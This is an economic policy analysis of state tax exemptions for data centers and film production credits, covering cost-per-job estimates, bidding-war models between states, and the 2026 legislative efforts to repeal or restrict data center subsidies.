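Justice and Shepherd used an input-output model to estimate that data centers in Georgia supported 28,350 jobs through construction and 5,471 through operations in 2025. If the exemption was responsible for all 33,821 jobs, it cost the state about $14,000 in waived tax per job that year. If it was responsible for 30 percent of them, or 10,146 jobs, it cost about $47,000 per job. The auditor's summary gives $42,646 for the 30 percent case because it first subtracts the additional taxes that the state collected.

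The totals that reached the public were the larger ones. *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*, from Atlanta's public radio station WABE, reported that data centers created 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. Those figures fairly describe the industry, but a reader could easily mistake them for the effect of the tax break.

Both totals also count jobs that last only during construction. Georgia's data centers directly employed an estimated 1,873 permanent staff in 2025. If the exemption accounts for 30 percent of those jobs, or about 560, the state waived roughly $840,000 per job that year. JLARC put the cost in Virginia at $223,125 per data center job, compared with $4,189 per job for the state's average incentive.

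Washington's exemption for urban counties cost about as much per job as Georgia's. According to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026), companies saved $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026 and reported adding 53 permanent jobs that pay a family wage, or $800,000 per job. They used the exemption only to refurbish existing data centers, and the legislative auditor recommended letting it expire because it had led to no new ones.

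Georgia's evaluators also estimate that if the state had collected the $474.2 million and spent it in the usual proportions on schools, health care and other services, it would have supported about 10,400 jobs, slightly more than the 10,146 they credit to the exemption. The exemption adds more value to the state's economy, about $2.86 per dollar compared with $1.32 for public spending. The earlier review had put the exemption's figure at $10.50. Because the exemption and public spending support nearly the same number of jobs, much of the exemption's advantage comes from income other than wages, such as business profits, and some of those profits go to owners outside Georgia.

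### Why counties come out ahead

Supporters of the exemption argue that these calculations leave out the largest tax data centers pay. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers provided 31 percent of local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. Officials there say the money has let them cut the tax rate on real estate. Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, has used its own data center revenue to build schools. County officials also say data centers need few public services because they bring few workers and little traffic.

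The Virginia Department of Taxation includes this local revenue. It estimates that data centers' investments and jobs in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.23 billion in waived sales tax. But it expects only $1.72 billion of that revenue, about 32 percent, to go to the state, which gives up about 74 percent of the waived tax.

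Applying the formula to each level of government, with the waived tax divided in the same proportion as in fiscal 2023, gives this:

| | Sales tax waived | Other taxes over five years | Result at 90% | Result at 30% | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | $2.39 billion | $1.72 billion | +$1.31 billion | −$1.16 billion | 58% |
| Local and regional | $0.84 billion | $3.63 billion | +$3.18 billion | +$0.50 billion | 19% |
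| Both | $3.23 billion | $5.35 billion | +$4.49 billion | −$0.66 billion | 38% |

Local governments gain even if only 30 percent of the data centers came because of the exemption, while the state loses more than a billion dollars. Virginia's legislature could recover some of that loss by giving less school aid to counties with large data center revenue, but the exemption itself does not return the money to the state.

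The department estimates that Virginia would lose $1.25 billion without the exemption. On its assumption of a 90 percent share, the loss would be $4.49 billion. The department subtracted the waived tax from what Virginia collects with the exemption, as though the state had paid out money that it never received. This mistake makes the exemption look worse, but other choices make it look better. The model counts all existing data center jobs as saved by the exemption, and it leaves out local incentives.

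Local incentives can be substantial. Justice and Shepherd obtained records for four large projects around Atlanta and combined them into a typical complex worth $2.28 billion. It would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect $27.8 million. Four projects are too few to show what is typical of Georgia, and Justice and Shepherd could not tell whether the tax breaks had influenced where any of them were built. In Virginia, some counties have cut their tax rates sharply to attract data centers, so $150 million of computer equipment would bring a county between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years, depending on its rate.

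Data centers can lower homeowners' property taxes. In East Wenatchee, Washington, which has a cluster of data centers, the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025, according to a document from the Washington Department of Revenue (2025). That drop would save the owner of a $400,000 house $800 a year. The document attributes it to the data centers but doesn't compare East Wenatchee with similar towns, and tax rates can also fall because house prices are rising.

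### Why income is not revenue

A June 2026 column in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, defended the data center exemption on different grounds. It cited the commission's figure of $6.1 million in personal income for every $1 million of the exemption, and asked whether it was wise to abandon a 6.1-to-1 return. Of the five categories of incentive the commission compared, only grants produced more personal income, at $15.1 million per $1 million. The data center exemption also returned 48 cents of revenue per dollar, compared with 17 cents for other sales tax exemptions.

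The $6.10 goes mainly to workers, and the state can spend only the part it taxes. Virginia's top income tax rate is 5.75 percent, so it collects at most about 35 cents of the $6.10 in income tax, plus some sales tax when workers spend their pay. The 48 cents already includes these taxes. If the state gives up a dollar and gets 48 cents back, it has 52 cents less for schools and roads, however much the workers earned. A legislature may reasonably decide that the income is worth the 52 cents, but it would be spending money to raise residents' incomes, as with any other spending program.

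The $6.10 also overstates how much better off the workers are, because an input-output model counts all their pay as a gain, as if they would otherwise be out of work. If an electrician earning $116,000 on a Virginia data center would otherwise have earned $100,000 wiring hospitals, the gain is $16,000. The overstatement is likely to be large in northern Virginia, where skilled builders have plenty of other work, and smaller in a region with high unemployment.

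The $6.10, like the 48 cents, depends on the but-for share. If the commission assumed 90 percent, a 30 percent share would reduce the income to about $2 per dollar of waived tax. The column also compares the $1.9 billion exemption in fiscal 2025 with the industry's average contribution of $9.1 billion to Virginia's economy in fiscal 2021 to 2023, when the exemption was much smaller. The $9.1 billion also includes the contribution of centers that would have been in Virginia without a tax break.

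## How states respond to each other's offers

A tax break becomes less effective as other states match it, which seems to have happened to Minnesota's data center exemption, but the state keeps paying for it. Critics conclude that all states would be better off if none of them bid. Defenders reply that bidding sends projects to the places that need them most. Which side is right depends on how much more a project is worth to one state than to another, and on whether officials can judge that difference.

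### A bidding war between two states

When two equally suitable states value a project equally, they raise their offers until the company gets the project's full value to them. But if a factory is worth $8 million to State A, where many people are out of work, and $5 million to State B, then State B drops out at $5 million. State A wins by offering slightly more and keeps nearly $3 million of the factory's value.

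Officials can misjudge what a factory is worth. If State A's officials expect $8 million from one that turns out to be worth $4 million, the state pays a little over $5 million to outbid State B and loses more than $1 million. If officials in both states expect $8 million from a factory worth $5 million, the offers rise to $8 million and the winner loses $3 million. The most optimistic bidder tends to win, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

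Companies usually prefer one site for ordinary business reasons as well. Suppose this one would earn $2 million more in State B because power is cheaper there. State A then has to make up the difference:

*winning offer = runner-up's offer + the extra profit the company would make at the runner-up's site*

State B will go up to $5 million, so State A needs slightly more than $7 million. In round numbers:

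| | Without subsidies | With bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company builds | State B | State A |
| Company's extra profit or subsidy | $2 million | $7 million |
| State A's gain | $0 | $1 million |
| State B's gain | $5 million | $0 |
| Total | $7 million | $8 million |

Bidding leaves the company $5 million better off and the two states together $4 million worse off. The total rises by $1 million, as defenders of bidding say, but the states' loss supports its critics.

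### What the bids have bought

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery 2025) applies this kind of auction model to about 400 subsidy deals that states struck with individual companies between 2002 and 2017. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, according to Slattery's summary in Microeconomic Insights.

For each deal, Slattery recorded the subsidy and the runner-up state, then worked backward through the formula above. For example, two identical car plants might go to Alabama for a $100 million subsidy and to Ohio for $140 million, with South Carolina the runner-up both times. If Alabama and Ohio differ only in their labor laws, the extra $40 million is what the company wanted in return for accepting Ohio's. Slattery repeated this across hundreds of deals to estimate what companies value in a site, then used those estimates to work out how much each state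 was willing to pay and where the companies would have gone without subsidies.

Without the bidding, about half of the companies would have gone to a different state. The combined value to companies and states would have been about 4 percent lower, so the bidding matched companies to states slightly better. But the states paid $40 billion for $13 billion in gains. Much like the example in the table, the real deals produced a small overall gain and a large transfer from states to companies.

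Even the 4 percent gain is a generous estimate. An earlier draft of *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery 2022) explains that the model assumes each state knows what a project is worth to it, which rules out the winner's curse and guarantees that bidding never lowers the total. Subtracting a conservative estimate of the fees companies pay consultants to run these contests cuts the gain from 4.3 percent to 1.2 percent. The rest soon disappears if states are even slightly too optimistic about a project's value. Governors facing re-election were willing to pay more for a factory than governors who could not run again, which suggests that some of what the model counts as a state's gain is the governor's own.

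States can easily be too optimistic about data centers. If Georgia's legislature had relied on the 2022 review, it would have had good reason to offer too much, because the review used a borrowed estimate that 90 percent of data center activity would not have happened without the incentive.

### Whether some places gain more than others

The case for bidding depends on projects being worth much more in some places than in others. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, found that they are. They studied what happened to a county's existing factories when a very large new plant opened nearby. Fast-growing counties are more likely to attract such plants, so the economists compared each winning county with the one or two that had narrowly lost, which they identified from a trade magazine's accounts of how companies chose their sites.

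In the seven years before a new plant opened, factories in the winning and losing counties became more productive at similar rates. Five years after the opening, factories in the winning counties produced 12 percent more than those in the losing counties from the same labor, machines and materials. The extra output was worth about $430 million a year in an average winning county. When the analysis used ordinary statistical controls instead of the losing counties, the new plants appeared to do harm. The choice of comparison matters at least as much here as in the studies of data center jobs.

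Some counties gained far more than the 12 percent average, and in others the existing factories became less productive. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that because gains differ, bidding may help match plants with the counties that gain most, but that if every county gained the same amount, bidding could give the whole benefit to the company. Their result supports the matching argument only if county officials know beforehand how much their county would gain, and the study doesn't show that they do. Wages also rose in the winning counties, so existing factories kept only part of the gain.

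The economists Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, however, found some direct job gains from using incentives to win individual companies but no strong evidence of wider economic growth, according to Route Fifty's *Tax Incentives Fail to Spur Broad Economic Growth, Study Finds* (2020). Both results can be true, since the earlier one concerns the productivity of existing factories and this one concerns the growth of whole local economies. But a state that pays for a plant because it expects growth across the economy is probably paying too much.

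Data centers are unlikely to produce the gains that Greenstone and colleagues found. Those gains were largest in factories that drew on the same workers and technology as the new plant. A data center with 50 permanent staff has few workers who could move to or from neighboring firms, and Bahar and Wright found hardly any technology employers near the big rural sites in Oregon and Washington.

Competition between places within a state appears to move even fewer projects. Mast (2020), in *Race to the Bottom?*, modeled New York localities that offer property tax breaks to individual businesses, and estimated that restricting which levels of government could grant the breaks would have reduced their total by 30 percent and barely changed where businesses went. Competition mostly lowered the taxes of these businesses, which were smaller than those Slattery studied and probably more tied to their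 area. This result may apply to some colocation centers, which have to stay close to their customers, but much less to a company looking for a place to train AI models.

### Offers that any company can claim

Slattery's auction model describes deals made for one company, such as Louisiana's with Meta. For most film credits and data center exemptions, the legislature sets the terms and any company that meets them can claim them. A state that raises its offer to match a rival therefore also pays more to companies that were already coming.

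The closest evidence on this kind of contest comes from tax credits for company research. Minnesota introduced the first state credit in 1982. By 2006, 32 states had one, and the average effective rate had grown about fourfold. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* uses state data from 1981 to 2004 to measure how research spending responded to its after-tax cost. In the long run, a 1 percent fall in a state's own cost raised research spending there by about 2.5 percent, and a 1 percent fall in the cost in other states lowered it by about 2.5 percent.

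Suppose a state with $1 billion of company research a year uses a tax credit to cut the cost of that research by 2 percent. If it acts alone, it gains about $50 million of research a year, but if every other state does the same, it loses that gain and still has to pay for the credit. Wilson concludes that nearly all of the gain came from other states. The estimates of the combined effect are imprecise, so the credits may have raised national research somewhat, but the evidence that they moved research between states is much stronger.

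*Preliminary Evidence on Film Production and State Incentives* (Swenson 2017) found a similar pattern in film. A few states gained, but there was no discernible increase in film employment or film businesses across the states as a whole between 1998 and 2011. Swenson attributes much of this to crowding out, because so many states were making offers at once. Button's finding that the television gains went mostly to early adopters is consistent with this explanation.

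*A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S.* (Ferrari and Ossa, 2023) uses a model of the national economy to estimate how much an all-out subsidy contest between states could hurt the country. In the model, companies and workers can move between states and do better when they are close to one another. A state that pays companies to move in gets cheaper goods and more business for its suppliers, while the states they leave lose both. The paper looks at broad subsidies that most medium-sized and larger businesses can claim, so its model fits exemptions better than Slattery's does.

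A state that could choose its ideal subsidy without any response from the others would spend $14.9 billion on average. That would raise its real income by 2.2 percent and lower real income in each of the other states by 0.2 percent, so each state has a strong reason to go first. If every state offered subsidies and kept responding to the others, real income would fall by an average of 1.1 percent, or about $900 a year for a household earning $80,000.

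The 1.1 percent figure compares a subsidy war with an economy in which the federal government has already corrected the inefficiencies that keep companies from locating and producing where they would do the most good. Without that correction, a subsidy war in the model would raise real income in every state, because the subsidies would reduce those inefficiencies. So the model doesn't show that escalation would leave Americans poorer than they are today.

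Ferrari and Ossa's research also suggests that states were still far from a subsidy war. Business incentives cost about $45 billion in 2015, roughly 30 percent of state and local business tax revenue, yet Ferrari and Ossa found that ending them would bring only a minimal gain. An early version, Ossa's *A Quantitative Analysis of Subsidy Competition in the U.S.* (2015), put the possible gain from ending the competition much higher, at up to 3.9 percent of real income in manufacturing. The change between versions is a reason to be cautious about both estimates, which also predate the rapid growth of data center exemptions.

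### How film incentives spread

*The Diffusion of State Film Incentives* (Leiser 2017) reports that six states had film incentives in 2000 and all but six had them by 2010. Button counts 146 changes to state film incentives between 2000 and 2012, compared with 49 to sales tax rates and 45 to corporate tax rates.

Film incentives spread quickly, and the evidence fits a nationwide rush better than a chain reaction in which each state adopts a credit after losing productions to a neighbor. A producer in Los Angeles can compare Louisiana with Michigan as easily as with Mississippi, so a state competes with every place where the production could shoot. In Button's data, incentives in nearby states did not reduce a state's own filming. Legislators who feared losing productions had no special reason to worry more about neighboring states than about distant ones.

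Some of the pressure came from inside each state. Leiser, who combined statistics with interviews, found that the size and sophistication of a state's existing film industry helped explain when it adopted an incentive. Studios, crews and equipment companies gain directly from a credit and can ask for one whether or not a rival state has acted. States can also adopt the same policy in the same years because they face the same recession or hear from the same lobbyists, and on a map this would look the same as competition.

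If film incentives spread as a national wave, a single state can do little to stop it. A state that drops out removes one of about forty offers, which gives the others little reason to follow. California more than tripled its film incentive budget while other states were repealing their programs.

### The film contest since 2025

The largest film states have raised their offers again, although much research suggests that the credits don't pay for themselves. Some of these states limit the total credits they give, while others limit neither the total nor the amount one project can claim.

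| State | Current offer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| California | $750 million a year | Up from $330 million |
| New York | $800 million a year | Up from $700 million |
| Texas | $300 million every two years | Lawmakers committed to it for ten years in 2025 |
| New Jersey | No limit on what one project can claim | Returned after a suspension that began in 2010 |
| Illinois | 35 percent base rate, with no cap on the program | Up from 30 percent |

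Illinois is an example of a state matching its rivals' offers. Governor JB Pritzker signed an increase in its film tax credit on December 12, 2025, and the increase applies to productions that started on or after July 1, 2025, according to Entertainment Partners' *Illinois Film Tax Credit Update 2025* (2025). A production that began in August had already chosen Illinois at the old rate, so the extra credit could not have influenced that choice.

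The Illinois law adds 5 percentage points for filming outside the Chicago area, 5 for a certified environmental plan and 5 for a television series that relocates to Illinois, according to TheWrap's *Illinois Expands Film Tax Credit Program Through 2039*. A series that qualifies for all three would get a 50 percent credit on spending that earns the base rate. The relocation bonus is the clearest case of one state paying to take production from another, since a series that moves from Georgia to Chicago adds nothing to total filming in the country. It is also well targeted, because series respond to incentives more than films do.

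The increase may cost Illinois more than the advertised 35 cents for each additional dollar of film spending. Film companies spent a record $703 million in the state in 2025, before the higher rates became law, according to *Lights, camera, tax credits!* (Hundsdorfer and Toner, 2026). If all of that had qualified at the base rate, the state would have owed about $211 million under the old law and $246 million under the new one, or $35 million more for the same filming. If the higher rate then raised spending by a fifth, to $844 million, the credits would come to $295 million. The state would pay $84 million more than it would have under the old law to attract $141 million of new spending, or 60 cents for each additional dollar.

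The developer Christopher Breakwell plans a $95 million studio in Wood River, a refinery town in southwestern Illinois, and told Hundsdorfer and Toner that the credit "certainly is the reason that we're investing here." He also said he was already looking at Illinois before he heard about the increase. Both statements may be true, which shows how hard it is to establish a but-for share by asking investors. Phillip Koch, a Chicago filmmaker, described the credit as the difference between making a decent living and perhaps having to move for work.

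Thom, whose research found few jobs from film credits, told the same reporters that the credits are "a way for governors to curry favor with a small group of people". Slattery's finding about governors facing re-election fits that view, though it concerns factories. A few thousand crew members have a strong reason to support a credit, while each taxpayer pays little for it. Illinois has issued nearly $1 billion in film credits over the past six years, or about $13 per resident a year. Kraft Foods and U.S. Bank are among the companies that bought or received the credits, which they used to lower their state taxes.

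Sixty-seven Illinois film businesses have also petitioned the state's congressional delegation to amend the proposed federal film credit, according to *Illinois film industry pushes for lower federal tax credit threshold* (Roche, 2026).

### How the data center exemption spread

States adopted data center exemptions in response to each other more than they did film credits. Virginia adopted its exemption after losing projects to North Carolina and other states, and Walczak gives two reasons for the timing of those losses. Data centers had become more expensive, so a tax on their equipment mattered more. Fiber networks had also spread, so companies no longer had to be near Ashburn to get a fast connection, and Virginia had more rivals.

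Other states then copied Virginia's conditions along with its exemption. Walczak points to the political appeal of signed agreements with companies, which let officials name specific projects as results of their policy. Announcing these projects doesn't show whether the companies would have come anyway, but it gives officials in other states a list of projects they seem to have missed.

Virginia was also a misleading model because states that copied its exemption did not get its fiber network, its cluster of internet companies or the federal agencies nearby. Walczak's account of lost projects is good evidence of why lawmakers acted, but it is weaker evidence that the exemption caused the boom that followed, because it relies on the order of events.

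Data center exemptions spread more slowly than film credits. Georgia adopted one eight years after Washington did. A data center that serves a particular region can go to only a few states, so a neighboring state's exemption is a more direct threat than its film credit. The weakening of Minnesota's exemption is the clearest sign of this, although Justice and Shepherd inferred the cause from the timing of the neighboring states' laws.

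Most states now have the exemption, so their offers largely cancel out, as they do when two bidders value a project equally. A state can still try to get ahead with a special deal for one company, as Louisiana did for Meta. Slattery's results suggest that states with weaker sites have to pay the most for these deals. Without subsidies, New York, California, Texas and Virginia would have kept all their companies or gained some, while many states in the Midwest and South would have lost most of theirs.

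Kentucky was late to offer a data center tax exemption. *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) reports that the state created one in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. The minimum investment to qualify ranges from $25 million in small counties to $450 million in the largest. Mark Sommer, a tax attorney, told Leddy that dozens of data centers are coming to the state, and credited its utilities, power grid, highways and airports. Those advantages could have attracted the data centers even if the exemption had little effect.

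Kentucky taxes electricity, however, at 6 percent, and many counties add 3 percent for schools. A center that draws a steady 30 megawatts at an illustrative 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay about $1.4 million a year in these taxes. If it were the size of Walczak's $1 billion model center, the exemption from Kentucky's 6 percent sales tax would save it about $11.6 million a year over its first ten years. The state and its schools would therefore recover roughly an eighth of the revenue lost to the exemption. Ohio has suspended its own exemption but does not tax the electricity, which narrows Kentucky's advantage.

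Illinois, another neighbor, has also stopped granting new agreements. In the bidding example, a state whose rival drops out can win with a smaller offer. Kentucky still competes with Indiana, Virginia and West Virginia, but for a project that had come down to Kentucky or Ohio, Kentucky may now be giving up more tax than it needs to. Its exemption is fixed in law, so the company would keep the difference unless the legislature changed the terms.

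## How subsidy programs shrink or end

State legislatures seldom take back a tax break, even after their own analysts find that it loses money. *The False Promise of Film Incentives* (Thom 2026) collects 28 evaluations of film programs that nonpartisan agencies in 23 states published between 1998 and 2018. All 28 found that the program cost the state more than it returned in tax revenue. Only 14 states had repealed or suspended a program by the end of 2017, and several of those have since restarted theirs. Data center exemptions looked just as secure until 2026, when lawmakers in at least 25 states tried to cut them back.

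### Why programs outlast bad reviews

Michigan spent about $500 million on film incentives from 2008 to 2015, or roughly $6 a year per resident, and few people will write to a legislator over $6. A studio that spent $10 million there got $4 million back, so it had a strong reason to write, as did the crews and equipment firms it hired. Thom (2016) points out that the number of people with a stake in the program grows with the spending. The state film office's staff also defend the program because their jobs depend on it, and legislators who voted for it don't like telling voters that they made a mistake.

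Governors can gain votes by offering an incentive even when it fails to attract the investment. *Pass the Bucks* (Jensen, Malesky and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in a national internet survey. The survey randomly varied what respondents heard about whether their state had won an investment and whether the governor had offered tax incentives for it, then asked about voting. Winning a project helped the governor, and helped more if the governor had offered incentives. A governor who offered more than rival states and still lost the project gained about 5.2 percent in votes, and 10.7 percent among independents. That was more than a governor gained from the same offer when the state won.

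These results come from surveys rather than votes, and they depend on what people know about the cost. In an interview with the Mercatus Center, a research center that is critical of business subsidies, Jensen and Malesky said the political benefit of subsidies disappears when people hear the cost described as higher taxes or less money for schools. They cited an estimate that Wisconsin could have cut its corporate income tax by 21 percent instead of giving billions to Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer.

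A governor therefore does best with a visible project and a hidden cost. Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, got both in 2021, when the legislature replaced a data center tax refund capped at $7 million in total with an uncapped exemption. Wolf told reporters he thought it was a good idea, "so I'll take credit for it", according to Huangpu and Caruso's *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa*. The state had known what it spent on refunds, but nobody has to report an exempt purchase. Its forecasts of the exemption's cost in fiscal year 2026–27 have since gone from $89 million to $45 million to $188 million.

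### What the industries spend to keep them

The film studios defend their credits partly by attacking the research. Their trade group, the Motion Picture Association, objected that one of Thom's studies ignored incentives in Canada and Britain and played down the job and wage effects it did find. The first objection was reasonable, but Thom's 2018 study of California did account for both countries and still found no effect on jobs. The association also called the work "academic malpractice", according to Bishop-Henchman's reply for the Tax Foundation, *Motion Picture Association Fails to Refute Damaging Film Tax Credit Study*. The evaluators of Georgia's film credit found positive returns only in studies that the association had paid for. Thom identifies one other such study, which Ernst & Young wrote for New York's film office.

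Data center companies have lobbied on a larger scale. Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* counts at least 37 industry lobbyists in Ohio, 22 of them working for Google. In Virginia, the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, donated more than $400,000 between 2024 and 2026. A group it set up spent at least another $700,000 on digital marketing in one year. The two sums together equal about 7 cents for every $100 of tax the state's exemption saved the industry in 2025. Before Wisconsin adopted its exemption in the 2023–25 budget, companies and business groups spent more than 200 hours lobbying for it, including 41 by Microsoft.

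Building unions are on the same side, since construction is where most of the jobs are.

### How film programs ended

Michigan shows how much it can take to end an expensive program. Its 40 percent refundable credit was among the most generous in the country. In 2010 the state senate's fiscal agency reported that the program had cost a net $28 million in 2009 and $101 million in 2010, and would cost $126 million in 2011. The legislature kept it for five more years. During that time the owners of a subsidized studio in Pontiac defaulted on bonds that Governor Rick Snyder's predecessor had backed with public employees' pension funds, and the pension plans had to cover millions of dollars in payments. A study commissioned by the state's film office put the return at 38 cents per dollar in 2014. Snyder and the legislature ended the program in 2015. Thom attributes the decision to turnover in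 the governor's office and the legislature, along with criticism, fraud and the pension deal.

In 2024 Michigan lawmakers proposed a new 30 percent film credit worth up to $2 billion over ten years, about three times as much per year as the old one. The proposal got through committee but failed in the House.

Iowa stopped its program in December 2009, before an audit found millions of dollars in improper payments, and revived it in 2025. Kansas suspended its credit for 2009 and 2010 to save money, reopened it, and closed it again in 2012. New Jersey suspended its credit in July 2010 and restored it in 2018, the year a new governor took office. It has since become one of the most generous bidders.

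Most states that ended their film incentives had spent little on them. The five states that had spent the least, according to USC's *Starstruck states squander millions of tax dollars on Hollywood productions*, were South Dakota, Idaho, Indiana, Montana and Maine. None had spent more than $1 million, and all five repealed their programs.

Thom and An tested this pattern statistically in *Fade to Black?* (2017). Each percentage-point rise in unemployment made states 24 percent more likely to adopt a film incentive, and falling unemployment made them more likely to drop it. States also followed the national trend in both adopting and ending incentives. But past spending mattered most, and once a state had spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, the chance of repeal was close to zero.

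Past spending may not be what makes a program hard to end, however. A program spends more the longer it lasts, so a large total partly reflects how much support it had all along. Either way, a program is easiest to end while it is small.

*Does Program Evaluation Affect Program Termination?* (Thom 2021) found that states were significantly more likely to end a film incentive program after an independent evaluation showed that its costs exceeded its benefits. Older programs and programs in states with more entertainment workers were less likely to end.

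### What states lost by leaving film

Button's preliminary estimates compare states that had repealed their incentives with states that had none. In the Studio System data, the gain in television series disappeared after repeal. In the IMDb data, states that had repealed still had about 27 to 30 percent more series, but that is weak evidence of a lasting industry because the incentives may not have raised the IMDb count at all. Film employment and total wages were lower after repeal in some estimates. Button thinks those drops continue a decline that began before the states adopted incentives.

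The film tax credit had not built a film industry, so a state that ended it lost only about one series a year, according to the better data, and saved the full cost of the credit.

### The data center reversal of 2026

At least 25 states considered bills to repeal or restrict data center subsidies, and eight passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Only Maine repealed all of its data center subsidies. In North Carolina, legislators took a bill that would have repealed the data center subsidy and rewrote it to repeal property tax exemptions for solar energy instead.

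| State | Action in 2026 | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed all its data center subsidies | Nothing |
| Alabama | Tightened the time limits | A shorter subsidy |
| Oregon | Paused subsidies for a study | Depends on the study |
| Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio | Governors paused the programs | The laws themselves |
| Nebraska | Governor barred data centers from the main business incentive program | The law itself |
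| Washington | Ended the break on replacement servers | The break on new centers, which the governor wants to end |
| Virginia | Taxed data centers' electricity for two years | The full exemption, until 2035 |
| Pennsylvania | Required reports on energy and water use | The full exemption |
| Texas | Held hearings | The full exemption, with a repeal bill promised for 2027 |

A governor can end a pause as easily as begin one, and a pause saves the state little money. Ohio's pause covers only new data centers, and existing ones keep their exemptions under long agreements with the state. Amazon's agreement, from 2014, could last until 2055. Officials first estimated that it would cost $77 million, but it may cost 20 times that. By contrast, a state that closes a film program stops paying most of the cost within a year or two.

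Washington has helped its budget more by taxing data centers that already exist. Governor Bob Ferguson's office expects about $60 million a year from taxing replacement servers. Ferguson now proposes to end the last exemption, which covers equipment and installation for new centers. That would raise a little over $25 million a year and needs the legislature's approval. Robinson reports that state senator Drew MacEwen called the plan another sign that business is not welcome, while a coalition of more than 100 organizations that wants a halt to construction said it falls far short.

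### Virginia taxes the power instead

Virginia's Senate Democrats, led by Louise Lucas, wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers before it expires in 2035. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats refused. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, they argued that repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could hurt the business climate. The dispute held up the state budget until late June, days before the government would have shut down.

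The compromise keeps the exemption but taxes data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 to June 2028, whether they buy the power or generate it themselves. If the tax brings in more than $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). (Robinson's article misprints the rate as $0.11.) Lucas told States Newsroom that she "didn't love" the deal but that the state had to have a budget.

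A center that draws a steady 30 megawatts will pay about $2.9 million a year. That is about a quarter of what a 6 percent sales tax exemption would save Walczak's $1 billion model center per year, on average, over its first ten years. The state can collect at most $600 million a year from these payments. Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026) puts the value of the exemption in 2025 at $1.6 billion.

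Spanberger's side had warned about how companies would view repeal, yet it accepted a tax that Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) calls unprecedented. A company comparing states will presumably subtract the tax from the subsidy and see that Virginia's offer has shrunk. The state has partly withdrawn from the competition while keeping its promise to companies already there.

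### What happened in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's legislature did not repeal the state's data center tax exemption in June 2026, although some reports say it did. Corbley (2026), in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*, wrote in July that a repeal had passed in late June. On June 25 the House voted 197 to 5 for H.B. 2198, which would only have repealed the exemption. The same day, the Senate voted 44 to 6 for H.B. 1667, a broad tax bill that included the repeal. Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026) describes both bills. The chambers never agreed on one text, so neither bill reached the governor, and the budget he signed on July 12 left the exemption unchanged. By early November, sixteen sites held exemption certificates, and *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm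 and colleagues, 2026) still described repeal as only possible.

Nearly every Pennsylvania legislator was on record supporting repeal of the exemption, but the repeal failed, and each party's leaders blamed the other. The six senators who voted no told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they also wanted to end the exemption but objected to other parts of the bill (*Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy*, 2026). Senator Katie Muth, who had opposed the exemption in 2021, said many colleagues voted for repeal for "show, so everybody can send out mailers". All of the House and half of the Senate were up for election in November.

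This looks like the reverse of Jensen and Malesky's finding. Governors in their experiment gained votes by bidding for a project that their state then lost, while Pennsylvania's legislators could hope to gain votes by opposing a subsidy that the state then kept. Lobbying may matter more in such cases than the vote totals suggest. The state chamber of commerce and a Pittsburgh building trades council both lobbied to keep the exemption. *Oppose H.B. 2198* (Riggleman 2026), the chamber's memo to House members, went out the day before the vote and persuaded almost nobody. But the exemption survived because leaders didn't finish the bill.

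Governor Josh Shapiro wanted to keep the tax break as a reward for developers who meet environmental and transparency standards, and he declined to say whether he would sign a bill repealing it. His plan passed the House 134 to 68, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Reporting the cost

An accounting rule is supposed to keep states from hiding what these programs cost. Statement 77 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets reporting rules for state and local governments, took effect in 2016. It requires governments to state in their annual financial reports how much tax revenue they gave up under agreements in which a company promises to do something useful in return, such as invest or hire. LeRoy and Tarczynska rely on this rule to argue that states should report data center exemptions as tax abatements.

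Fourteen states still don't report how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), which summarizes a Good Jobs First study. They are Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. The board can't fine a state that ignores its rule.

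Of the eight states in the table that repealed, restricted or paused a subsidy, only Alabama is on that list of fourteen states. The fourteen make up more than a third of the states with subsidies, so if disclosure made no difference, two or three of the eight would probably be on the list. The sample is small, and a state with a very large bill may find it harder both to hide the cost and to keep paying it. But the pattern fits what Jensen and Malesky found about voters who learn what a subsidy costs.

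Texas shows that a published total isn't enough. In 2013 and 2015, the state's fiscal analysts projected "no significant fiscal impact" from its data center tax exemption, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At a Senate hearing on July 27, officials from the comptroller's office said the latest forecast, $3.2 billion over two years, was almost certainly too low. They had approved 59 more certifications this year and expected about 10 a month from then on.

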